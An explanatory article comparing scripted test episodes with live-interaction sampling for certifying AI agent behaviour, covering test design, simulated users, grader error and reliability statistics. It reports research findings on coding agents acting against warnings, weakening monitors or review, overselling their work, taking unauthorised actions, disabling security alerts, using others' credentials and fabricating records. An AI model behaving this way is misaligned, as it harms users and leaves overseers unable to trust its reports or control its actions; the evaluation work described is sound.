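# Certifying AI behaviour: scripted test episodes compared with sampling live interactions

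## What do a scripted suite, a live sample and a behavioural certificate consist of?

A behavioural certificate is a statement about how an AI system will act in use that others, such as customers, business partners or regulators, may rely on. Testers can gather evidence for it by writing situations in advance and running the system through them, or by judging a sample of its interactions with real users.

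Much of the vocabulary for comparing the two comes from software reliability engineering, which estimates how often programs fail. In that field, reliability is the probability that a system works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that this definition assumes agreement on what counts as a failure and which demands the system will face. AI agents have no established convention for either. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) found no published standard for stating, in a form an outsider could test, what a deployed agent may do and under what containment.

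### The example and its terms

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a company wants to certify that its coding agent acts against an explicit warning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The warning might be a line in the user's message ("leave the production database alone"), a comment in a configuration file that forbids manual edits, or command output saying that the next step will delete data. Developers measure such behaviour. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its agents bypass explicit denials, and has compared how often its models respect warnings in tests and in production.

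An episode is one complete run of a system through a situation, from the first input to the last action. For the coding agent, it runs from the user's request to the agent's final command. An episode is judged as a whole because an agent may read the warning, acknowledge it, and delete the table twenty steps later. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends testing agents on complete task trajectories. In real use the matching unit is the session, and its limits also have to be decided. If a user comes back the next morning and carries on, the rate depends on whether that counts as one session or two.

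The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the behaviour occurred. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the coding agent, a program can check whether the protected table still exists, but it can't easily decide whether a warning was explicit or whether the user later withdrew it. The company needs human reviewers or a language model with a written rubric to judge those questions. All of these graders make mistakes, which is why Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred. If violations in this example occurred at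 the certified limit, a grader that raised a false alarm in 1 session in 1,000 would flag about ten sessions without a violation for every real one.

How often each kind of situation occurs in real use is the usage distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. The formal version in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) splits all possible inputs into K kinds and gives each a probability, p₁ to p_K, which the assessor estimates from a log of past use. Prevalence is the share of real interactions in which a given behaviour occurs. If the agent acts against warnings in a fraction f_k of the sessions of kind k, then

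prevalence = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K.

Most coding sessions probably contain no warning, but they still count in the denominator. If a warning appears in 1 session in 20, then "fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions" means fewer than 1 in 500 of the sessions where the agent had a warning to ignore. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of twenty.

### Degrees of scripting

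A scripted suite is a fixed set of episodes whose situations the testers write in advance. Suites differ a good deal in how much of each episode the script fixes.

The simplest scripted test sends one fixed prompt and grades one reply. The prompt could describe a repository, quote the warning and ask which command to run next. This test costs little to run and is easy to repeat, and Anthropic notes that single-turn tests were the main method for earlier language models. But because the agent never acts, the tester learns only which command it would propose, which may differ from the one it would run forty steps into a job.

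A script can also fix all the user's turns in a conversation, such as a request, then a complaint that the work is slow, then a demand to finish it now. Every system under test then faces the same pressure in the same order. The weakness is that the user's messages stay the same whatever the agent replies. If the agent asks which database the user meant, the next message does not answer the question.

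A simulated user removes that awkwardness. The tester writes a persona and a goal, and a second language model improvises the user's lines. τ-Bench and its successor τ²-Bench, which Anthropic gives as examples, test customer-service agents this way in settings such as retail support and airline booking. The drawback is that the user's behaviour, as well as the agent's, can vary between runs of the same episode.

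The most elaborate scripts build a full environment with working tools. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 such risk tasks for coding agents, each with its own repository and any services it needs. The plan for each task specifies the engineering job, the trap, the cue that should alert a careful agent, a harmful path, a safe path and the evidence that will distinguish the two paths. The agent must encounter the trap to finish the job, so it cannot avoid the trap by luck.

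Programs then check what happened. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an agent installs a malicious software package that secretly sends credentials to an outside server. The transcript shows an ordinary installation, and only the receiving server's records reveal the theft. They also pair each risk task with a harmless version without the trap, and score an agent's safety only on tasks whose harmless version it can complete. Otherwise, an agent too weak to complete the installation would leak nothing and look safe.

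For the warning example, a task of this kind might contain a migration script whose header forbids running it on live data, a request that makes running it tempting, and a check on the data afterwards. A tester could also add a simulated user. In such an environment, the testers set the starting state and the rules, but the agent chooses its own actions, so a test script no longer determines what happens. The testers still choose the situations, as they do in every format from the single prompt to the full environment.

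### Live samples and replay

Live sampling leaves that choice to the users. The company draws sessions at random from the system's real use and has a grader judge each one.

The research group Transluce did something close to this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It collected 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and its own traffic, and had a language model judge each transcript against a rubric. A second model then argued against every finding the judge had marked as severe. Transluce reported severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakens checks or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions. It reported severe overselling, where the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it was, in 1.8%.

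These prevalences apply to a particular collection of sessions. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Many other sessions required no review, so evasion could not occur in them.

A live sample can only represent the records it was drawn from. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. They left out enterprise customers, traffic from outside developers' software, the coding product Codex, and conversations with file attachments. They accept that their production rates best describe this filtered set of conversations. If a company certified a coding agent using a similar sample, the certificate would cover only some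 of its customers.

Replay means giving a new model the opening of a recorded real conversation and judging how the model continues it. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and used it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur once a model was in use.

### Conformity claims and prevalence claims

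A certificate can contain two kinds of claim. A conformity claim is that the system does the right thing in each situation on a list. A prevalence claim is that a behaviour is rarer than a stated rate in real use. The claim that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the coding agent's sessions is a prevalence claim.

Suppose the agent passes 500 of 500 scripted episodes. This directly supports a conformity claim, since the claim is about those 500 situations and the testers checked every one. The main reservation is that language models vary from run to run. An agent that fails each episode an average of once in 1,000 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of passing all 500 when each is run once. A careful conformity claim therefore includes the number of runs per episode.

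The same result may provide almost no information about prevalence. In the following example, which uses invented figures, developers at two customers, A and B, use the same agent.

| Where the warning appears | Share of A's sessions | Share of B's sessions | How often the agent acts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 95% | Cannot occur |
| In the user's message | 3% | 3% | Never |
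| In a file the agent opens | 1.5% | 1.9% | Never |
| Deep in a long build log | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1 in 20 |
| Prevalence | 2.5 per 10,000 | 0.5 per 10,000 | |

If the testers put all their warnings in user messages and files, the agent passes 500 of 500, but the certificate would be false for customer A and true for customer B. Running more episodes of the same sort would never reveal the difference. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability user-specific. Zhao cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension tasks and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the reliability that the evaluators inferred.

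If the testers had drawn the 500 episodes independently and at random from the usage distribution, the result would be evidence about the prevalence of failures. Rare situations would appear in the test about as often as in use, and simple statistics could convert the number of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. But 500 episodes without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is about sixty times the limit the company wants to claim. As a compromise, testers can pick risky situations more often than they occur and then weight the results to correct for this. They still need the usage distribution, because the weights depend on how often each situation occurs.

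People who write test suites rarely choose the cases at random, because they are looking for failures. Williams and colleagues describe the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Neither a bad score nor a perfect one therefore measures how often failures occur in real use. Feng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risk tasks. Each of those tasks contains a trap, so the figure does not mean that one real session in five ends in harm.

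Zhao makes the same point with an old study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed in the study would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults improves reliability less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Conformity is still no less important a claim. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable whatever the system's overall performance, and to fix and retest until none remains. If a known sequence of steps leads an agent to wipe a customer's database, the customer will want proof that the sequence no longer does so, however rarely it would occur.

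### What a complete certificate names

For the coding agent, a complete prevalence certificate might read as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2 of the agent, with the exact model version |
| Tools and instructions | File editor, command line, access to one repository; standing instructions of a given date; a person approves every merge |
| Behaviour | The agent takes an action that an explicit warning, still in force, forbade; version 3 of the grading rubric |
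| Population of use | All sessions by business customers |
| Bound | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Expiry | One month, or any material change to the model, tools or instructions |

Tools and instructions have an entry because the whole system is being tested. A model poses different risks with production passwords than with read-only access, and Feng and colleagues found that the software around a model affected safety most for the stronger models. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach their proposed profile to a deployment, which includes the model, its tools, its credentials and the environment in which it runs. The rubric needs a version number because a stricter grader will find more violations in an unchanged agent.

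The bound describes the agent's behaviour, while the confidence describes how strong the evidence for that bound is. Zhao's illustrative claim for a customer-support system states the two separately. Under that claim, a given version is accepted for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%.

A conformity certificate needs most of the same entries, but with the list of situations and the number of runs instead of the population and the bound. The worked example for a coding agent by Hsu and colleagues is mostly of this type. It permits the agent to read code, run tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), forbids it to merge or deploy, and sets pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. It lapses after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls materially change.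 If a company updates its agent every week, the change clause will usually end the certificate well before the month ends.

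## What can a scripted suite show, and where does the script mislead?

Before release, a company has no live sessions of its new agent to sample, so it has to rely on scripted tests. Even after release, some situations are too rare to wait for. In the earlier example, warnings deep in a build log appeared in 0.1% of customer B's sessions. The company would have to sample about 100,000 of those sessions to see 100 such warnings, but a tester can write 100 episodes that each contain one.

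Other situations are too dangerous to wait for, which OpenAI gives as one reason to provoke failures rather than rely on observing a system in use. A test can make the failure harmless. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran coding agents in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, so agents could leak passwords without harming anyone.

### What control adds

Whoever writes a test episode knows the right answer, because they planted the facts. In a live session, a reviewer has to work out what the user wanted and whether a warning still applied. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) specifies the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Meta's *ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments, compares every change an agent makes with a list that human annotators prepared. On 450 hand-labelled runs, this checker agreed with the human labels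 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that received the whole run and the criteria.

A check this precise can reject valid solutions. The ARE checker accepts only one set of changes, so an agent that sends the correct message through a different app fails. Naik and colleagues threw out tasks with several equally good solutions for a similar reason. Suites built this way probably contain tidier tasks than real users bring. The warning example is less affected, because its grader only has to detect one forbidden action and can ignore the agent's other steps.

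Scripted episodes are also repeatable. An ARE environment runs identically from the same starting state and random seed, although the agent inside it still varies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing that variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, because this changes the behaviour under test. It is safer to run each episode several times and average the scores. In one of Miller's examples, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. More runs can remove at most two thirds of the original variance in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

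Finally, a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. In one pair of episodes from Naik and colleagues, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days. In the first version, the order tool returns five orders. In the second, it returns three, with two blank fields and a summary that still gives the total as five. If an agent repeatedly invents the missing orders in the second version and makes no such errors in the first, the incomplete data is the cause. For the coding agent, a tester could keep the repository and the job fixed and move the same warning from the user's message to a file header, then to the middle of a build log. In live sessions, such differences occur alongside others. Users who write warnings in their messages may also be doing riskier work.

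### Comparing two releases on the same episodes

Suppose the company wants to know whether release 4.3 of its agent ignores warnings less often than release 4.2. It has a suite of trap episodes, which provoke far more violations than real use does. Assume that release 4.2 acts against the warning in 20% of them and release 4.3 in 15%. Miller gives a formula for the number of episodes needed to detect such a difference:

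n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected (0.05), and V is the variance of the difference between the two releases' results. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

If each release runs on its own independently drawn episodes, the two variances add. V is then 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875, and n is about 900 episodes per release, or 1,800 runs in total.

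Now suppose both releases run on the same episodes, with these invented results:

| Result on an episode | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Both releases heed the warning | 77% |
| Only release 4.2 violates it | 8% |
| Only release 4.3 violates it | 3% |
| Both violate it | 12% |

The violation rates are still 20% and 15%, but V is now 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and n falls to about 340 episodes, or 680 runs. Fewer episodes are needed because the releases get the same result on 89% of them, where the difference is zero. With separate samples, one release may draw more of the hard episodes by chance, so the company needs a larger sample to average this out.

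Pairing saves more episodes when the two systems tend to fail the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that pairing typically halves the variance. In this example that would mean about 450 episodes. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the variance further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on which two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

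Two mistakes can make such a comparison look stronger than it is. The first is to count ten wordings of one warning as ten independent episodes, when an agent may well pass all of them or fail all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. The second mistake is to make many comparisons and report only the best. Comparing every pair among four releases takes six tests, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one false alarm among six uncorrected tests at up to 26%.

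### Building and checking three recent suites

None of this arithmetic helps if the episodes are bad. The suites by Qu and colleagues, Naik and colleagues, and Petrova and Burden (*Pressure Reveals Character*, 2026) illustrate three ways of checking their quality.

| Suite | Episodes | Systems tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 904, on 37 behaviours such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown | 24 models | Pass rates from 42.8% to 90.0% |
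| Qu and colleagues | 1,000, on 24 kinds of unauthorised action during harmless coding jobs | 20 combinations of agent software and model, 500 runs each | Unauthorised actions in 19.5% of runs, ranging from 4.8% to 57.2% |
| Naik and colleagues | 580, in six business domains such as email and customer service | 6 models, each in 3 agent frameworks | Best combination scored 74.8 out of 100 |

Petrova and Burden wrote some scenarios by hand from documented incidents and generated others with language models, and people reviewed every generated one. They then had participants rate 100 of the scenarios, with five raters for each. They report the average, 4.10 on a scale of 1 to 5, as overall realism, but it includes ratings for clarity, relevance and fit to the behaviour under test. The two ratings closest to the ordinary meaning of realism were the lowest, at 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for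 plausibility. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score to the suite's deliberate attacks, which are not meant to be typical. A plausible scenario can also be rare, so ratings like these can't show how often scenarios occur in actual use.

The grader was the model Claude Opus 4.5. On 50 conversations, its scores correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.84), and its verdict of pass, borderline or fail matched theirs in 70% of cases. Agreement was much lower on which of the listed failures had occurred, so the grader's overall scores deserve more trust than its explanations of them.

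Qu and colleagues built their episodes by combining a type of unauthorised action, a way for the user to grant or refuse permission, a job template and a set of starting files. This gave about 21,600 combinations. Removing near-duplicates left 3,914, and seven automatic checks cut those to 1,000. One check requires that a cautious agent can finish the job. Another uses three reference runs (cautious, moderate and overeager) and keeps the episode only if the less careful runs set off progressively more traps, which removes episodes that trap every agent or none. None of the checks tests whether a developer would ever make such a request, so the remaining episodes have working traps but may not be realistic.

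Naik and colleagues relied more on people. A language model generated each scenario, including the request, the tools' responses and the correct sequence of calls. The team ran the scenarios on three production agents, and at least two annotators reviewed each one independently. The team kept a scenario only if its annotators approved it, and used the rejections to improve the generator's instructions over three rounds. These checks matter because generated tasks can be impossible. In one discarded scenario, a customer asked for the refund status of all returned orders, but the tool for listing orders could not identify which had been returned. The supposedly correct sequence of calls relied on four assumed order numbers.

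The results also show why episode length matters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on one-step tasks and 51.2 on tasks with seven dependent steps. Most of the suite's tasks have between one and three steps, and a company whose agent works for hours should not rely on a suite of such short tasks.

The results from the two agent suites differ on how much the software around the model matters. Naik and colleagues found that changing the framework moved a model's score by only 2 or 3 points. Qu and colleagues found that the software accounted for 56% of the variation in unauthorised actions and the model for 21%. The results probably differ because Naik and colleagues gave every framework the same instructions and tools, while Qu and colleagues ran complete products such as Claude Code and OpenHands. A company certifies a complete product, so the setup Qu and colleagues used is closer to its situation.

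### Fixed lines and simulated users

Fixed user turns can make a conversation awkward and, in a test of warnings, can also change what the user has authorised. Suppose the user's second turn is fixed as "Yes, go ahead", written to answer "Shall I start the migration?" A more careful release responds to the warning with "This file forbids running the script on live data. Should I run it anyway?" The fixed reply now gives permission to run the script despite the warning. If the grader misses this, it records a violation against the release that behaved better.

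Testers can keep the wording fixed but make the turns conditional. In many of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, the user sends a follow-up only if a second model decides that the tested model has begun to give way. In ARE, a checker inspects the agent's work each turn before the next message goes out. Conditional turns prevent some of the messages that don't fit the model's reply, but testers still have to foresee every branch.

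A simulated user removes that burden but needs limits of its own. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) of Meta require theirs to raise every request from the original conversation and add none. It may answer a question only if the answer is in its prepared information, and it must reword messages as little as possible and stop once it has raised all the requests. Before using it to judge agents, they also require evidence that repeated runs with an unchanged agent preserve the task and give stable results.

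Without such checks, a change in the simulated user can look like a change in the agent. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that, for most tasks, the number of user turns varied by one to three between runs with the same instruction. *TurnFlow* (2026) notes that when a conversation is built on a false premise, differences in the simulated replies can determine whether anything prompts the agent to seek clarification.

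In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench, changing only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than many developers would hope to see between two releases.

Real people also did a selection of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 39% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 31% of the time. Some of the mismatch between simulated and human results may be chance, since five runs give little information about how hard a task is, but the simulations were clearly a poor guide.

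It's also hard to tell whether a simulated user is any good. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as dropping the user's requirements or stopping early. Three published sets of checks each caught only five or six of the faults. All three missed a simulated user that favoured a particular agent, and even gave users that approved broken work higher combined scores than unaltered ones. The team's own checks caught all ten faults, but the team had also designed those faults. Overly agreeable users are a particular problem for the warning example, because a simulated user that says "fine, run it" at the first objection has withdrawn the warning, and the episode no longer tests anything.

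Simulated users also weaken the paired comparison. After the first exchange, the two releases are in different conversations, so their results agree less and the company needs more episodes or more runs of each episode. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that the simulated user should be an explicit part of the benchmark. This means a certificate should name the simulated user's model and instructions alongside the rubric version. Where the agent can do the whole job from one request, leaving out further user turns is simpler.

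### Failures the author did not imagine

A suite tests only for failures that its designers thought of. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their suite may miss failures that emerge only in deployment or that take specialist knowledge to foresee. In a case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. Someone writing tests for whether agents ignore instructions would probably not have thought to test whether they apply them too broadly.

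Generating variants widens the range of situations a suite covers with little extra work. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, a tool that generates scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Petrova and Burden used part of it for their suite. ARE's developers made 320 new scenarios from 160 existing ones without any new annotation, for example by adding random tool failures. But variants mostly stay close to what the suite's designers supplied. Qu and colleagues' thousands of combinations still cover only 24 kinds of unauthorised action, and coverage measures based on a list of hazards cannot reveal a hazard missing from the list.

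OpenAI goes further with auditor agents, which alter a task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This method again reduces repeatability, because each model faces a different test. To address this, OpenAI validates findings that expose gaps in its fixed suite and turns them into fixed tests. A company can make a similar compromise with generated variants by generating them freely, then freezing the set before comparing releases.

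### Rates that depend on the test

The failure rate on a provocative suite depends heavily on how hard its designers try to provoke failures. Qu and colleagues devoted part of each system's runs to the kinds of episode in which it had failed most often, and added small pressures to the prompts and files. On 12 combinations of agent and model that an earlier fixed suite had also covered, they recorded unauthorised actions in 22.1% of runs, compared with 9.8% in the earlier suite. Differences in grading and in some model versions explain part of the gap.

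Qu and colleagues describe their figure as an "elicitation rate, not prevalence", and conclude that rates from fixed suites are lower bounds. That conclusion is reasonable for how often a determined tester can provoke the behaviour. It doesn't follow for ordinary use, where the rate may be far below both their figure and the rates from fixed suites.

The evidence is mixed on whether provoked rates move in the same direction as real ones. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its test of heeding warnings also tended to do better in production. But Williams and colleagues looked at 13 kinds of undesired behaviour whose rate in production had changed by a factor of more than 1.5 between models, and deliberately challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of them, about what chance would give. A paired comparison can therefore show that release 4.3 does better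 on the suite, but not that customers will see fewer ignored warnings.

### When every model passes

Suites also become less informative as models improve. All 24 models received identical scores in 27 of Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios, and nearly every model scored close to the maximum on several behaviours. These suites tested models no newer than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, so current models probably have even less room to improve their scores.

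When failures are rare, a suite needs many episodes to tell two releases apart. Suppose release 5.0 violates warnings in 1% of the episodes and release 5.1 in 0.5%. If release 5.0 alone fails in 0.7% of the episodes and release 5.1 alone in 0.2%, the formula for paired comparisons gives about 2,800 episodes to detect the difference, even though the failure rate has halved. Harder episodes would make the difference easier to detect, but the company can't compare scores on a new suite with earlier scores unless it also runs the old releases on the new suite.

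An episode that every release passes is still worth keeping in a suite used for a conformity claim, because a later change to the model or its tools could bring back an old failure.

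## How strong a claim can a sample of live interactions support?

When a company judges a random sample of real sessions, the strength of the claim it can make depends mainly on how many sessions it judges and how accurately.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the coding agent acts against explicit warnings in a fraction p of its sessions. A randomly drawn session is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independently drawn sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs a sample so large that an agent with rate p would pass it without a violation at most 5% of the time:

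(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean sessions.

A single violation does not rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. The company then needs the probability of zero or one violations to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 4.74/p

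| Limit to be certified | Sessions needed with no violation | Sessions needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The company should choose between these plans before it sees any results. If it judges 30,000 sessions, finds one violation and only then extends the sample to 47,000, a bad agent has two chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

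An agent that meets the limit can still fail certification. If it violates warnings in 1 session in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 clean sessions. At 1 in 100,000, its chance of passing is 74%, or 92% if the company has planned for 47,000 sessions and one permitted violation. The agent's violation rate therefore has to be about a tenth of the limit before the company can expect to certify it.

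### What breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the company draws sessions randomly and independently, that use stays the same while the certificate is valid, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

Privacy exclusions often make a sample unrepresentative, as with the enterprise customers missing from OpenAI's ChatGPT sample. Suppose the coding company can sample only 80% of its sessions and shows that the violation rate among them is below 1 in 10,000. If the rate in the other 20% is 1 in 1,000, the overall rate could be as high as 2.8 in 10,000. The company could not discover this by judging more of the sessions it can access. It has to limit the certificate to the customers it sampled, or persuade some of the others to share sessions.

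Whether the sessions are independent depends on how the company draws the sample. Sessions from the same user tend to be alike, which doesn't affect the claim if the company draws each session separately from the full log, but weakens it if the company saves effort by choosing 3,000 users and judging ten sessions from each. With a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 30,000 sessions then give only as much information as about 16,000 independent ones, and the company can only claim a limit of about 1.9 in 10,000. The correlation could easily be higher, since one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases in Transluce's collection.

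How people use an AI system also changes over time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there was no way to measure a program's reliability in one environment and predict it in another. A sample from March therefore supports a claim about June only if the users and their tasks are similar in both months.

Updates to the agent cause the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Strictly, the company has to restart its count with each release, so if it updates the agent every week, it has to judge 30,000 new sessions every week.

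### When the grader makes mistakes

Grader errors do the most damage when violations are rare. Assume that the grader catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of clean sessions. If the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, the results for 100,000 sessions look like this:

| | Sessions | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 10 | 9 |
| Without a violation | 99,990 | 100 |
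| Total | 100,000 | 109 |

The grader flags about 11 sessions in 10,000, eleven times the true rate. Even an agent that never ignored a warning would produce about 30 false flags in 30,000 sessions, so the company could not apply the zero-failure bound to the grader's raw output.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen people for a rare disease. They can correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

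true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.00100) / (0.900 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.09% instead of the true 0.10%, the estimate doubles to 2.1 in 10,000. If it assumes 0.11%, the estimate is negative. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would need about 380,000 sessions known to be clean. Even if it knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a margin of error of about ±2.3 in 10,000.

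It is better to have people review every flagged session. With 109 flags per 100,000 sessions, this isn't much work, and it removes the false alarms as long as the reviewers are accurate. The company can then use a grader that flags sessions more readily and so catches more violations. A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 reviews per 100,000 sessions.

Violations that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If the grader catches a fraction s of violations, the number of clean sessions needed rises from 3/p to 3/(sp), which is about 33,000 if it catches 90% and 60,000 if it catches 50%. But the company has to know s. In the example, only one of the roughly 99,900 unflagged sessions contains a violation, so reviewers who checked a few hundred would almost certainly miss it. The company can instead plant known violations and count how many the grader catches, although invented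 violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Failure rates too low to observe

Much lower limits are hard to establish because they require so many sessions. Engineers of safety-critical software had reached this conclusion by 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

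They also considered extrapolating from the improvement developers see as they fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini observed similarly diminishing returns in a command-and-control system, where the average time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time grew by a factor of 12.

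Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30,000 sessions without a violation, the coding agent has an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one, but only a 23% chance of completing the next 100,000 without one. Similarly, an observer must see a billion hours without failure before there is an even chance that the next billion will also be free of failure.

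A developer's record can justify a more favourable starting opinion of a new release, though it helps less than one might hope. If all of the company's last n releases met the target and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next release still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because a new product is rarely as similar to the old ones as the calculation assumes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the writers of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommend statistical testing for the most demanding category of software but accept that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

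### Driving miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They used American death, injury and crash rates as benchmarks and calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability.

| Evidence wanted, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
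|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

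Google's project later became Waymo, which has since accumulated the miles in service. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury. On its safety website, Waymo gives the reduction in serious or fatal crashes as 47, which implies about three for its cars and about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can strongly affect a count as small as three, but even the upper 95% confidence limit on the expected number is about eight, a sixth of the human figure.

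Waymo could show an 82% reduction in injuries without driving billions of miles because the difference is so large. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, a few million miles are enough. Deaths are still too rare to assess separately, because Waymo has driven 220 million miles and 275 million would be required even if nobody had died.

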